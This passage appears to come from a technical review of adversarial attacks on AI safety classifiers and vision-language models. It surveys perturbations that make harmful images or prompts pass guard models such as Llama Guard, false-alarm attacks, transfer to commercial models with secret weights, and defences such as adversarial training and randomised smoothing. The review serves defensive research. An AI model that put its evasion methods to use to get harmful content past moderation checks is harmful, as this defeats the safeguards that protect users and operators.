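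At a larger budget of 128/255, the model classified 82% of the harmful prompts as safe, and removing the limit did not increase this share. Changes that are hard to see were therefore enough to cause most of these errors. Without a limit, PGD can turn the image into anything, so the model probably detected many of the remaining 18% from their text. In image editing, such large changes would usually defeat the attacker's purpose, because the uploaded image still has to show whatever they want to edit.

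The user controls everything that an image generator's input check judges, as with Llama Guard 3 Vision when it classifies prompts. An output check judges the generated picture, which an attacker can influence only indirectly. This is a second reason to have an output check, besides its ability to resolve ambiguous requests. Meta also recommends classifying both prompts and responses.

The advantage may be smaller for image editing than for chat. A chatbot's written answer contains none of the uploaded pixels, but an edited photograph can look almost identical to the upload, so some of the attacker's changes might survive the edit and affect the output check too. Meta's experiment did not measure how often this would happen, because its model judged only text responses.

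### Tests of newer classifiers

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) includes a white-box attack on a sexual-image detector made by LAION, an organisation that publishes large collections of web images. The detector is a CLIP image encoder with a small classifier on top. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the detector's accuracy to 0%.

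Llama Guard 4 did no better in a test with text. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared an ordinary GCG attack with an adaptive version designed to get past the guard model too. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each guard model caught.

| Guard model | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
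| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |

The adaptive test used only 50 prompts, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. A developer who ran only the ordinary attack would have concluded that all three models were robust. The paper attributes the models' failure partly to their separation from the chatbot, which lets an attacker work on evading the guard and on getting a harmful answer more or less independently.

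*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found a similar contrast in a classifier that judges chatbots' responses. Surrounding harmful responses with harmless text, such as a polite introduction, reversed only 3.4% of the classifier's correct verdicts. A suffix optimised using the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 (70%). Two people checked a sample of 80 of the study's reversed verdicts and found that all the responses were still harmful.

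This was a small study by one researcher, and the optimised suffix was part of the text the classifier was judging, as in Meta's 75% result. But Gao gave the search only 50 steps, so a longer one would probably have fooled the classifier more often. A classifier's resistance to changes a person might think of is evidently poor evidence that it will resist those a computer has optimised.

*UnsafeBench* reports more encouraging results for a version of LLaVA trained further on the paper's own labelled pictures. This version still judged 92.6% of the test pictures correctly after PGD and 93.6% after DeepFool. On pictures from another collection, the figures were 88.6% and 88.4%. Llama Guard 3 Vision also had further training for safety classification but did far worse. However, Meta's perturbation budget of 8/255 was about three times as large as *UnsafeBench*'s, and its model had to judge text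 as well, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the training.

### Making harmless requests look harmful

All the attacks on guard models described so far are meant to make harmful content look safe. In a footnote, Chi and colleagues mention the reverse, making safe content look harmful, but write that it "does not seem to be a useful goal". This makes sense if the attacker is the user, who gains nothing by having their own request refused, but somebody else may want it refused.

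*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who slightly alters harmless pictures and posts them on image-sharing sites or social media. Other people download the pictures and upload them to an editing service, whose guard model refuses their requests. The attacker could be a competitor who wants to make the service look unreliable. Users cannot see the alterations and may lose trust in the service. Its operator might turn the guard model off to stop the complaints.

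The paper calls this threat unexplored, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) had already studied a similar attack using text. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, they found that adding about 30 characters could make Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of safe requests. That attacker needs a way to insert text into other people's prompts, for example by tampering with their software. An attacker who uses altered pictures doesn't need this access, because people upload the pictures voluntarily.

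Shi and colleagues tested four guard models: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They took 100 everyday pictures from each of two datasets and confirmed with Llama Guard 3 Vision that they were safe. The attacker in this scenario does not know what users will write, so the team had a language model invent 10 realistic requests for each picture and did not use them to develop the attack. For a picture of a teal van, the requests included painting it cherry red and removing the background. The team replaced any request that caused a refusal when paired with the unaltered picture, so that every refusal in the test would be due to the alterations.

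The perturbations made the guard model's embedding of a harmless picture resemble its embeddings of many different unsafe pictures. With a budget of 16/255, they caused false alarms for 75.6% to 85.9% of unseen requests on one of the two datasets, depending on the guard model. At 8/255, the range across both datasets was 70.4% to 80.6%. Llama Guard 3 Vision also flagged the altered pictures about three quarters of the time when no text accompanied them, so the attack does not depend much on what users write.

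The team could also choose which rule the picture would appear to break. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 80.6% of the requests as violent crimes when the team targeted that category, and 79.8% as sex-related crimes when they targeted that one. This could do more harm than an ordinary refusal, because if a service suspends accounts after repeated violations in a serious category, an innocent user could lose their account over harmless pictures.

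Several limits make the threat less severe than these success rates suggest. The most important is that the attacker needs the weights of the guard model being attacked. When Shi and colleagues tested pictures made for one guard model on the other three, the success rate was only 0.7% to 3.7%. They attribute this to the models' different image encoders and present it as an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service, since that service would keep working. But the low rate also means this version of the attack would probably fail against a service with its own secret model, although other studies disagree about how well perturbations transfer.

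Routine processing of uploaded images reduces the attack's success only slightly. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression at quality 75, to 67.0% after Gaussian blur and to 61.4% after average smoothing. The perturbations were not designed to survive any of these operations, so an attacker who accounted for them might see an even smaller drop.

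It is less certain whether users would notice the changes. Shi and colleagues call them imperceptible and support this with example pictures and an automatic measure of similarity. By that measure, the pictures were clearly further from the originals at 16/255, twice the typical budget, than at 8/255. Grain would also be easier to see in the smooth parts of a picture at the larger budget.

An attacker must also get people to use the altered pictures. Altering a few random photographs of vans would affect hardly anyone, since people can find plenty of others online. A popular meme template or a widely shared news photograph would work better because thousands of people may upload the same file. People could also use the technique to protect themselves, by altering their own photographs before posting them so that editing services refuse to turn them into sexual fakes. The alterations transfer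 poorly between models, however, so this would work only against services whose guard model they had targeted.

Adding more checks to a service can also make it easier for an attacker to cause false alarms. If one alarm is enough to block a request, an attacker who wants to get a harmful picture through has to fool every check, but one who wants a harmless picture refused has to fool only one. Suppose a service has three checks, and an altered picture has an independent 20% chance of reversing each verdict. A harmful picture then has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of getting past all three, while a harmless one has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of setting off at least one. A company that adds a public guard model to its own secret classifiers makes evasion harder, but it also gives anyone who downloads that model a way to cause false alarms.

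## Whether perturbations carry over from one model to another

The attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision used its public weights, but companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their classifiers secret. The protection this secrecy gives depends largely on how well perturbations made on a surrogate model transfer to the secret one.

Published transfer rates vary widely. The false-alarm pictures in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* worked on other guard models at most 3.7% of the time, whereas a method from 2026 changed how commercial chatbots described images in more than three quarters of attempts. Much of the difference comes from what the attacker wants the model to do and how much effort goes into making the perturbation transfer.

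### How attackers seek transfer

Two models with different weights can make the same mistakes. Developers train vision models on similar web pictures and captions, so the models rely on many of the same visual patterns. A perturbation that exploits a shared pattern can transfer, but one that exploits a quirk of the surrogate probably won't.

Most attacks try to make one picture's embedding resemble another's. Let E_s be the surrogate's image encoder, v the original picture and u a picture of something else. The attacker looks for changes δ, within the budget ε, that make

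cos(E_s(v + δ), E_s(u))

as large as possible, so that the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. If the target model groups pictures in a similar way, it will treat the altered picture as though it showed u, and might describe a street as a bowl of fruit. This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only moves the embedding away from that of v and accepts whatever mistake results.

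Attackers can also search for a perturbation that misleads several surrogates at once (an ensemble), which makes it less dependent on any one model. For the same reason, many methods also vary the pictures at random during the search. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) combined both techniques in attacks on CLIP.

How well a perturbation works on the surrogate model is a poor guide to how well it transfers to other models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of altering a picture so that a model describes it with a chosen sentence. One matched the picture's embedding to that of the sentence, and the other matched it to that of an illustration of the sentence. On a CLIP surrogate, matching the sentence worked much better, with a similarity score of 0.57 against 0.30. But when they gave the altered pictures to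 BLIP, a captioning model, matching the sentence raised the caption's similarity to the chosen sentence only from 0.45 to 0.48, while matching the illustration raised it to 0.76. The perturbations made by matching the sentence apparently relied on details of the surrogate that other models do not share.

### Early tests on chatbots

Zhao and colleagues tested six open models with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using encoders such as CLIP and BLIP as surrogates. The table shows how similar each model's answer was to the sentence they wanted it to give, for unaltered pictures, for pictures altered on a surrogate, and for altered pictures they improved further by querying the target model. They did not report success rates.

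| Target | Unaltered | Transfer only | Transfer and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Transfer alone worked well on BLIP and UniDiffuser but had almost no effect on Img2Prompt and LLaVA. The BLIP result may not be pure transfer, because BLIP was also a surrogate. Adding queries made the attack more effective on every model, most of all on Img2Prompt, so poor transfer offers less protection if a service allows unlimited attempts.

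The first tests on commercial chatbots followed a few months later. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered 100 pictures by up to 16/255, using three public image encoders as surrogates. The attack was untargeted and counted as a success only if the chatbot misidentified the main object. Bard did so for 22% of the pictures, OpenAI's GPT-4V for 45% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot for 86%. Microsoft's Bing Chat misidentified the main object in 26% and rejected another 30% because it detected noise in them.

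In a small test on 20 pictures, attacks fooled Bard more often when they were built on an ensemble of surrogate models. Attacks built on a single surrogate succeeded with at most one picture, those built on two succeeded with two or three, and those built on all three succeeded with four. Attacks on whole open chatbots misled Bard only 10% of the time, less often than attacks on image encoders. Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do.

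Bard also had two safety checks on uploaded pictures, one that refused pictures of people's faces and one that refused violent, bloody or pornographic pictures. To get past the face check, the team used three public face detectors as surrogates. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they got 4% of the pictures in a high-resolution collection and 8% in a low-resolution one past the check. Doubling the budget raised these figures to 7% and 38%.

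The check for violent and sexual pictures was easier to fool: the attack succeeded on 36% of 100 pictures. The team used general image encoders for this attack because some public detectors of such content are small classifiers built on CLIP or a similar encoder. Google had not published the design of either check, but the difference in success rates could be explained if this check relied on features like CLIP's.

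### Commercial models in 2026

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called O-Attack and compared it with earlier ones on recent models. Each attack tried to make a model describe one picture as though it were an unrelated target picture. A language model scored how closely the description of the altered picture matched the description of the target, and Nie and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. A success therefore means that the two descriptions were broadly similar, though the model may not have described the target accurately.

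The table shows average success rates on six commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (2025) | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack (2025) | 14.7% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 (2026) | 33.2% | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack (2026) | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
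| O-Attack (2026) | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack all used the same three public CLIP encoders as surrogates, so the gains among them come from better searches. O-Attack matches embeddings from several of the encoder's later layers instead of only the last one. It reached 60.0% with one surrogate and 82.2% with four, barely more than with three. On a wider set of ten commercial models, it averaged 77.1%, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3.

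Nie and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and success rates depend heavily on the target model and how success is scored. The title of the paper that introduced M-Attack claims a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but M-Attack succeeded 29.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' test. GPT-5.4 may be harder to fool than the older models. Some of the models Nie and colleagues targeted may also be smaller members of their model families, since their paper cites the Flash-Lite model for Gemini 3.1.

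Even so, the results are strong evidence that perturbations can transfer to models whose weights are secret. When the same six companies' models had to answer questions instead of describing a picture, the altered pictures reduced their average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

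The most relevant test for image services used unsafe pictures from *UnsafeBench*. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each picture contained a particular kind of unsafe content (illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content). Perturbing the pictures cut GPT-5.5's recognition rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

These were general-purpose models answering a question about a picture, and a service's own guard model may be more robust because of its training. The perturbation budget was presumably 16/255, the paper's default. Changes of that size are easier to notice, but this hardly matters to users who alter their own uploads.

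### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make images that would cause any vision-language model to give useful answers to harmful questions. They used more than 40 open models and built 18 of them so they could vary the image encoder, the language model and the training separately.

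The attacks always succeeded on the model they targeted, usually within 500 steps, and the same picture worked with many different harmful questions. But it had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Three more pictures, each made for a different ensemble of eight models, worked on every model in their own ensemble and on none outside it. This failure to transfer is more striking because the search formula sets no limit on how much a picture can change.

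To find out when transfer was possible, the team tested nearly identical models. Four had started with the same weights, and three of these had received additional training data. A picture made for the model without the additional data raised the other three models' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. More training on the same data also weakened the effect. A picture made for a model after one pass through its training data raised the score of a version trained for three passes from 30% to only about 40%.

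Pictures made to work on eight models closely related to a target usually transferred to it almost perfectly, but an outsider would rarely have access to that many models closely related to a company's secret one. One kind of closely related model resisted even these pictures. It had the same starting weights as the others, but its developers had first trained the connection between the image encoder and the language model in a separate stage.

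Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments covered many models and give good reason to think that image jailbreaks are much harder to transfer than perturbations that change how a model describes an image. They do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and better methods can overturn a negative result. In Zhao and colleagues' 2023 test, transferred perturbations had almost no effect on LLaVA, but O-Attack misled a later version 95.5% of the time. The two tests differed in budgets and goals, but the earlier result clearly did not guarantee robustness.

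### Changes to data and changes to representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on the data a model receives from attacks on its representation, the internal numbers it computes from that data. Their explanation is that different models can respond to the same data in much the same way while storing the information differently, so changes to the data can transfer but changes to the representation usually do not.

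Suppose two classifiers each represent a picture with two numbers, one for danger and one for brightness, and base their verdict only on the danger number. The first stores them in the order (danger, brightness) and the second in the order (brightness, danger). If an attacker alters the pixels so that a gun looks like a banana, the danger number falls in both classifiers. But if the attacker subtracts 1 from the first stored number, this lowers the danger number in the first classifier and only the brightness number in the second.

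The general version uses a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose one network computes w · φ(x), and a second computes the same function with the representation φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights w̃ = Qᵀw. If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both networks still give the same output. If the attacker adds δ to the representation instead, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are generally different.

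If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker on the second. The average size of its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is about

√(2/(πH))

For a representation with 768 numbers, like those in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, this is about 3%.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on other classifiers as on the ones used to create them. Perturbations of the internal numbers worked on the classifiers used to create them but rarely on others. The smallest budget was 0.25, about eight times 8/255 if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the test provides little evidence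 about how well barely visible changes transfer.

Experiments on language models compared changes to embeddings with changes to text. Adding specially chosen embeddings in front of a prompt made the attacked model answer harmful questions but had little effect on independently developed models. The embeddings did transfer among 13 closely related versions of one Llama model. Experiments on vision-language models used text suffixes, which are changes to data. In some cases a suffix made on two models worked every time on another model, and in others it never worked. This partial success fits the earlier finding that reworded prompts can get past filters the attacker has never queried.

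Uploaded pictures are the difficult case because an image encoder processes the pixels, and the language model receives only internal numbers. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, a small network called an adapter converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. They compared the numbers immediately after the adapter and found that no two models represented pictures similarly. When they skipped the adapter and directly attacked the numbers entering the language model, the jailbreaks did transfer. This suggests that differences between adapters were the main obstacle.

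The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier failures, which is perhaps unsurprising because Schaeffer is an author of both papers. But Gupta and colleagues studied only models with adapters, and companies may build their models differently. The distinction between data and representation also depends on which part of a system one considers, so it is easier to apply after an experiment than before it. A similarity measure that reliably predicted transfer would make the theory more useful, but the researchers say their measures have not been proved sufficient for this.

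### Misreading a picture and disobeying training

The positive and negative results are compatible if one separates two goals, making a model misread a picture and making it ignore its safety training. Most vision-language models learn to recognize what a picture shows in much the same way, because their developers train them on similar pictures and descriptions. A perturbation that makes a street resemble a bowl of fruit to several encoders therefore has a good chance of misleading another. No training teaches models to treat a particular pattern of pixels as an instruction to ignore their safety training. An attacker who wants this effect has to exploit a quirk in how a particular image encoder, adapter and language model work together, and another combination will probably not share it.

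Nie and colleagues' measurements support the first half of this account. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the later layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of the image encoders in two open vision-language models, LLaVA and InternVL. CKA is high if pictures with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, even if one model's activations are a rotated version of the other's. Nie and colleagues found considerable similarity in these layers, and sometimes more before the last layer than in it.

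CKA would be a poor guide to whether changes to one model's activations transfer to another model, because rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged but can make the attack fail. Gupta and colleagues found some pairs of unrelated language models with CKA values as high as 0.99, even though their activation directions had almost nothing in common. Attacks on the activations mostly failed to transfer between these models. CKA is a more sensible measure for changes to pixels, where transfer depends on whether the models agree about which pictures are alike.

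Perturbations transfer more easily between models with similar encoders. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Perturbations made on a CLIP-based detector transferred strongly to the other CLIP-based detectors. Those made on two detectors of other designs had success rates of at most 34.5% and 18.5% on the rest. Among the open models targeted in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have a different one.

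A shared image encoder is neither necessary nor sufficient for a perturbation to transfer. O-Attack used only CLIP models as surrogates and had a success rate of 83.2% on Qwen 3.5 and 90.4% on InternVL 3.5, but only 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks failed to transfer even between models with the same image encoder.

An attack on a classifier is closer to making it misdescribe a picture than to making it disobey, because a guard model that no longer recognises forbidden content can pass it while still following its policy. In Nie and colleagues' examples, the models described violent pictures as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen, and then judged them safe. The same applies to a chat model that can refuse to call an image generator, since it has no reason to refuse a picture it misreads as harmless. The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer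 between models is therefore little reassurance that attacks on classifiers will also fail to transfer.

The false-alarm attack in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* seems to contradict this, because it was also meant to change what a guard model recognised, yet it transferred badly. However, the attack optimised each set of pictures for one guard model, without aiming for transfer. Dong and colleagues also had little success with single surrogates in 2023, and methods have improved greatly since. A version of the false-alarm attack designed to transfer might do much better.

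### What an attacker needs from an image generator

Most attackers also need the generator to return the picture they want. Let t be the instruction, v the original picture and v′ the altered one. If the input check would have refused the original request, the attacker needs

F(t, v′) = 0 and G(t, v′) ≈ G(t, v)

so that the generator makes nearly the same picture as it would have made from the original. The output check must also let the result through.

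The two conditions can conflict. A perturbation that makes a classifier label a photograph of a man as a kitchen may also mislead the generator, and an instruction to put handcuffs on the man will fail if the generator doesn't detect a man in the picture. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar in UniDiffuser, which can both describe and generate pictures. When it described an altered picture and then generated a new one from that description, the new picture had completely different content from the original.

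A perturbation that misleads the classifier may also spoil the generator's result, and how much this lowers the attacker's success rate depends on how often the two effects coincide. Suppose a perturbation misleads the classifier 80% of the time and spoils the result 70% of the time. The attacker succeeds only when the classifier is misled and the result is still usable. If the classifier is misled every time the result is spoiled, the attacker succeeds in only 10% of attempts (80% − 70%). The success rate can't exceed 30%, because the result is usable only 30% of the time. If the perturbation never affected the generator, the success rate would be 80%.

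How often a perturbation affects the generator probably depends on the system and the edit. A check that uses the generator's own image encoder should make the conditions harder to meet at the same time, as sharing a text encoder did for disguised prompts. An edit such as brightening a picture requires little understanding of what it shows, so it might succeed even if the generator misreads the content, whereas adding an object in the right place requires more understanding.

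Few of the published transfer results test both conditions. Nie and colleagues' test on unsafe pictures measured only whether the models recognised the content, with no generator involved. The RAID results also cover only detectors. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured whether chatbots obeyed harmful requests. Dong and colleagues came closest. Some of their altered pictures got past Bard's check for violent and sexual content and were still described correctly, so a perturbation can hide content from a classifier without hiding it from the model behind it. But they did not count these pictures, and they tested whether the model could describe pictures, not edit them.

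Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that a small change to the input image could lead open diffusion models to generate forbidden content that also got past the check on the output image.

An attacker who wants to cause false alarms has an easier task, because a refusal ends the request regardless of what the generator would have made. The success rate of this attack is therefore the rate at which perturbations transfer to the classifier.

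The wording of a service's policy can also make an attack less likely to carry over. Some moderation systems compare a picture's embedding with the embeddings of secret phrases, such as "a photo of a pistol". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, found that pictures altered to match one exact phrase often failed to match similar ones. One picture that a model misclassified as "A photo of an elephant" was no longer misclassified when the label was changed to "A huge elephant". The altered pictures' embeddings were also so unusual that simple statistical tests ranked the pictures as the most suspicious in a set. When the team optimised pictures for many phrases at once and kept their embeddings close to those of ordinary pictures, the pictures matched a wider range of wordings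 and were harder to detect. Keeping the exact wording secret may therefore stop a crude attack but not one designed to work with many possible wordings.

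## What makes a classifier harder to fool

Keeping a classifier secret makes attacks harder to build, but the classifier is still just as sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Developers can train it to be less sensitive, add other tests around it, or limit how often anyone can try to get past it.

### Adversarial training for images

In adversarial training, developers attack the current version of a model at every training step and then adjust its weights so that it handles the altered inputs correctly. If θ stands for the weights, x for a training picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss, the goal is to find

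min_θ Σ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)

where the sum runs over the training pictures and δ over all changes within the budget ε. The inner part, max_δ, is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change to each picture. The outer part, min_θ, is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. These extra steps make training slower, and a model trained against a weak search may still fail against a stronger one.

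Many vision-language models process pictures with CLIP's image encoder, so a developer can make the encoder robust and leave the rest alone. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this by minimising

Σ max_δ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. Training pulls the embedding of each altered picture towards the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered picture. This requires no labels. Ordinary pictures also keep roughly the same embeddings, so the new encoder can replace the old one in an existing model without further training. The whole procedure took about 0.2% of the computing power needed to train CLIP.

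The table shows average accuracy on 13 image datasets, covering subjects such as cars, flowers and pets, that the team did not use in this training.

| Image encoder | Unaltered | Altered by up to 2/255 | Altered by up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained with a budget of 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| Trained with a budget of 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

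This is a large gain against white-box attackers, but the attack still caused errors on more than half of the pictures. Training against perturbations of up to 2/255 also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, by only 2 percentage points for pets but from 62.6% to 25.4% for satellite pictures. A service would therefore have to measure the loss on the kinds of pictures its own policy covers.

The robust encoders did better against attacks that try to force one particular answer, which is harder than causing just any mistake. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the chatbot LLaVA produce sentences they had chosen. With a budget of 4/255, they succeeded every time against the original encoder and never against the encoder trained at that budget.

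The protection weakens as the changes get larger. In a small test with 40 harmful requests, a picture altered by up to 16/255 raised the number of harmful answers from 12 to 24 with the original encoder, but only from 13 to 15 with the robust one. At 64/255, the numbers rose to 36 and 23. Adversarial training therefore helps most when the attacker has to keep the changes invisible, for example to plant false-alarm pictures online. People who upload their own pictures can make larger changes.

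To reduce the loss of accuracy, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text back into training, but uses higher-quality text than the bare class names of earlier methods.

### Adversarial training for text

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied the same formula to CLIP's text encoder. They replaced the pixel budget with a limit on how many characters the search could change, set at one during training. They also ruled out changes that created a new English word, because a robust encoder doesn't need to treat "bear" and "beer" alike when the generator should draw something different for each.

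The next table shows how accurately one version of CLIP recognises objects in pictures and sorts news articles by topic. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses this version's text encoder.

| Robust encoders | Pictures, unaltered | Pictures, altered by up to 2/255 | News, unaltered | News, one character changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
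| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each robust encoder protects only its own kind of input, so checking text and pictures together would require both. Even that may not be enough, because the team trained the encoders separately and did not test them against attacks that change text and picture together.

The robust text encoder also works inside an image generator. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how well pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched the original captions. After the two most damaging character changes to the captions, the score fell from 31.5 to 23.0 with the original encoder and from 31.0 to 25.2 with the robust one. The same changes raised the share of pictures that triggered the generator's safety filter from 0.64% to 2.16% with the original encoder, but only from 0.46% to 0.62% with the robust one. The captions were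 harmless, so a more robust generator could reduce the number of pictures blocked because of typing errors.

A generator whose text encoder handles misspellings better will probably also produce more accurate images from misspelled forbidden words. Upgrading only the generator's encoder could therefore help people whose misspellings get past a blocklist. The classifier needs a robust encoder too, ideally the same one.

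Abad Rocamora and colleagues used image search as a stand-in for CLIP-based filters and did not test a safety classifier itself. The original and robust encoders both ranked the right picture first for about 49% of unaltered queries. After two character changes meant to make a query resemble an unrelated text, the original encoder did so for 30.7% of queries and the robust encoder for 40.2%. The robust encoder's training targeted misspellings and stray characters. It did not include replacing whole words, because this often changes the meaning, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who reword their prompts.

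### Randomised smoothing

A better attack can always lower the robust accuracy measured in an experiment. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, for an individual input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard reference for the method.

The service makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. Let p be the probability that the classifier flags a noisy copy, and suppose the service blocks the picture if p is greater than a threshold τ. A small change to the picture only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely, so p cannot fall far. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the service will still block the picture after any change of length less than

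r = σ (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the classifier's weights and unlimited computing power.

With σ = 0.25, p = 90% and τ = 50%, r is about 0.32, which protects against much smaller changes than the usual pixel budget allows. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 8/255 gives a change of length about 12.2. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the same picture, moves each value by only about a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

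An operator can increase the radius r by lowering the threshold τ. With τ = 5%, the same picture has a radius of about 0.73. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) use thresholds far below 50% in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* because they want to guarantee that unsafe inputs stay flagged. Lower thresholds probably cause more false positives, since a harmless picture is flagged if it looks unsafe in only a few noisy copies.

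The other drawback is computing power, because the service has to estimate p by running the classifier many times. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough, with minimal loss. The loss can still matter for an individual picture. Suppose the classifier flags every copy, σ is 0.25, τ is 50%, and the operator wants 99.9% confidence. Then 10,000 copies support a radius of about 0.80, and 100 copies support a radius of about 0.38. Even 100 runs of a large guard model for each request would take a lot of computing power.

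A request with both text and a picture needs a joint certificate. Delattre and colleagues show that separate certificates for the two parts cannot simply be combined. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of noisy copies and the threshold is 50%. The worst permitted change to either the text or the picture might reduce the share to 60%. Neither change alone would bring it below the threshold, but both together could. They derived a certificate that covers a given number of changed tokens and an image change of a given length at once, and tested it on combinations of text and pictures that are harmful only together.

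A certificate guarantees that the verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. If a classifier misses a violating picture, smoothing may just make that mistake more stable. The guarantee also covers only changes up to the stated length, and a longer change can still be invisible to people. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that used such changes to cause errors with valid-looking certificates. Cropping a picture or rewording a prompt will usually exceed the limit too.

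### Preprocessing and perplexity tests

Compressing, blurring or resizing an uploaded picture before classifying it takes less computation and disrupts perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. This processing can have little effect even when the attacker did not expect it. Shi and colleagues' pictures, for instance, still caused false alarms most of the time after such processing.

An attacker who expects preprocessing can include it in the search for a perturbation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this is possible even if a step has no usable gradient, because the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation. If the step is random, the attacker can average over many runs. Preprocessing therefore mainly stops people who reuse perturbations made for a different system. In image editing, it also creates a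 mismatch if the service classifies the compressed copy but edits the original.

For text, a perplexity test can detect the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. A language model estimates how probable each token is, given the tokens before it. For a prompt with n tokens, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

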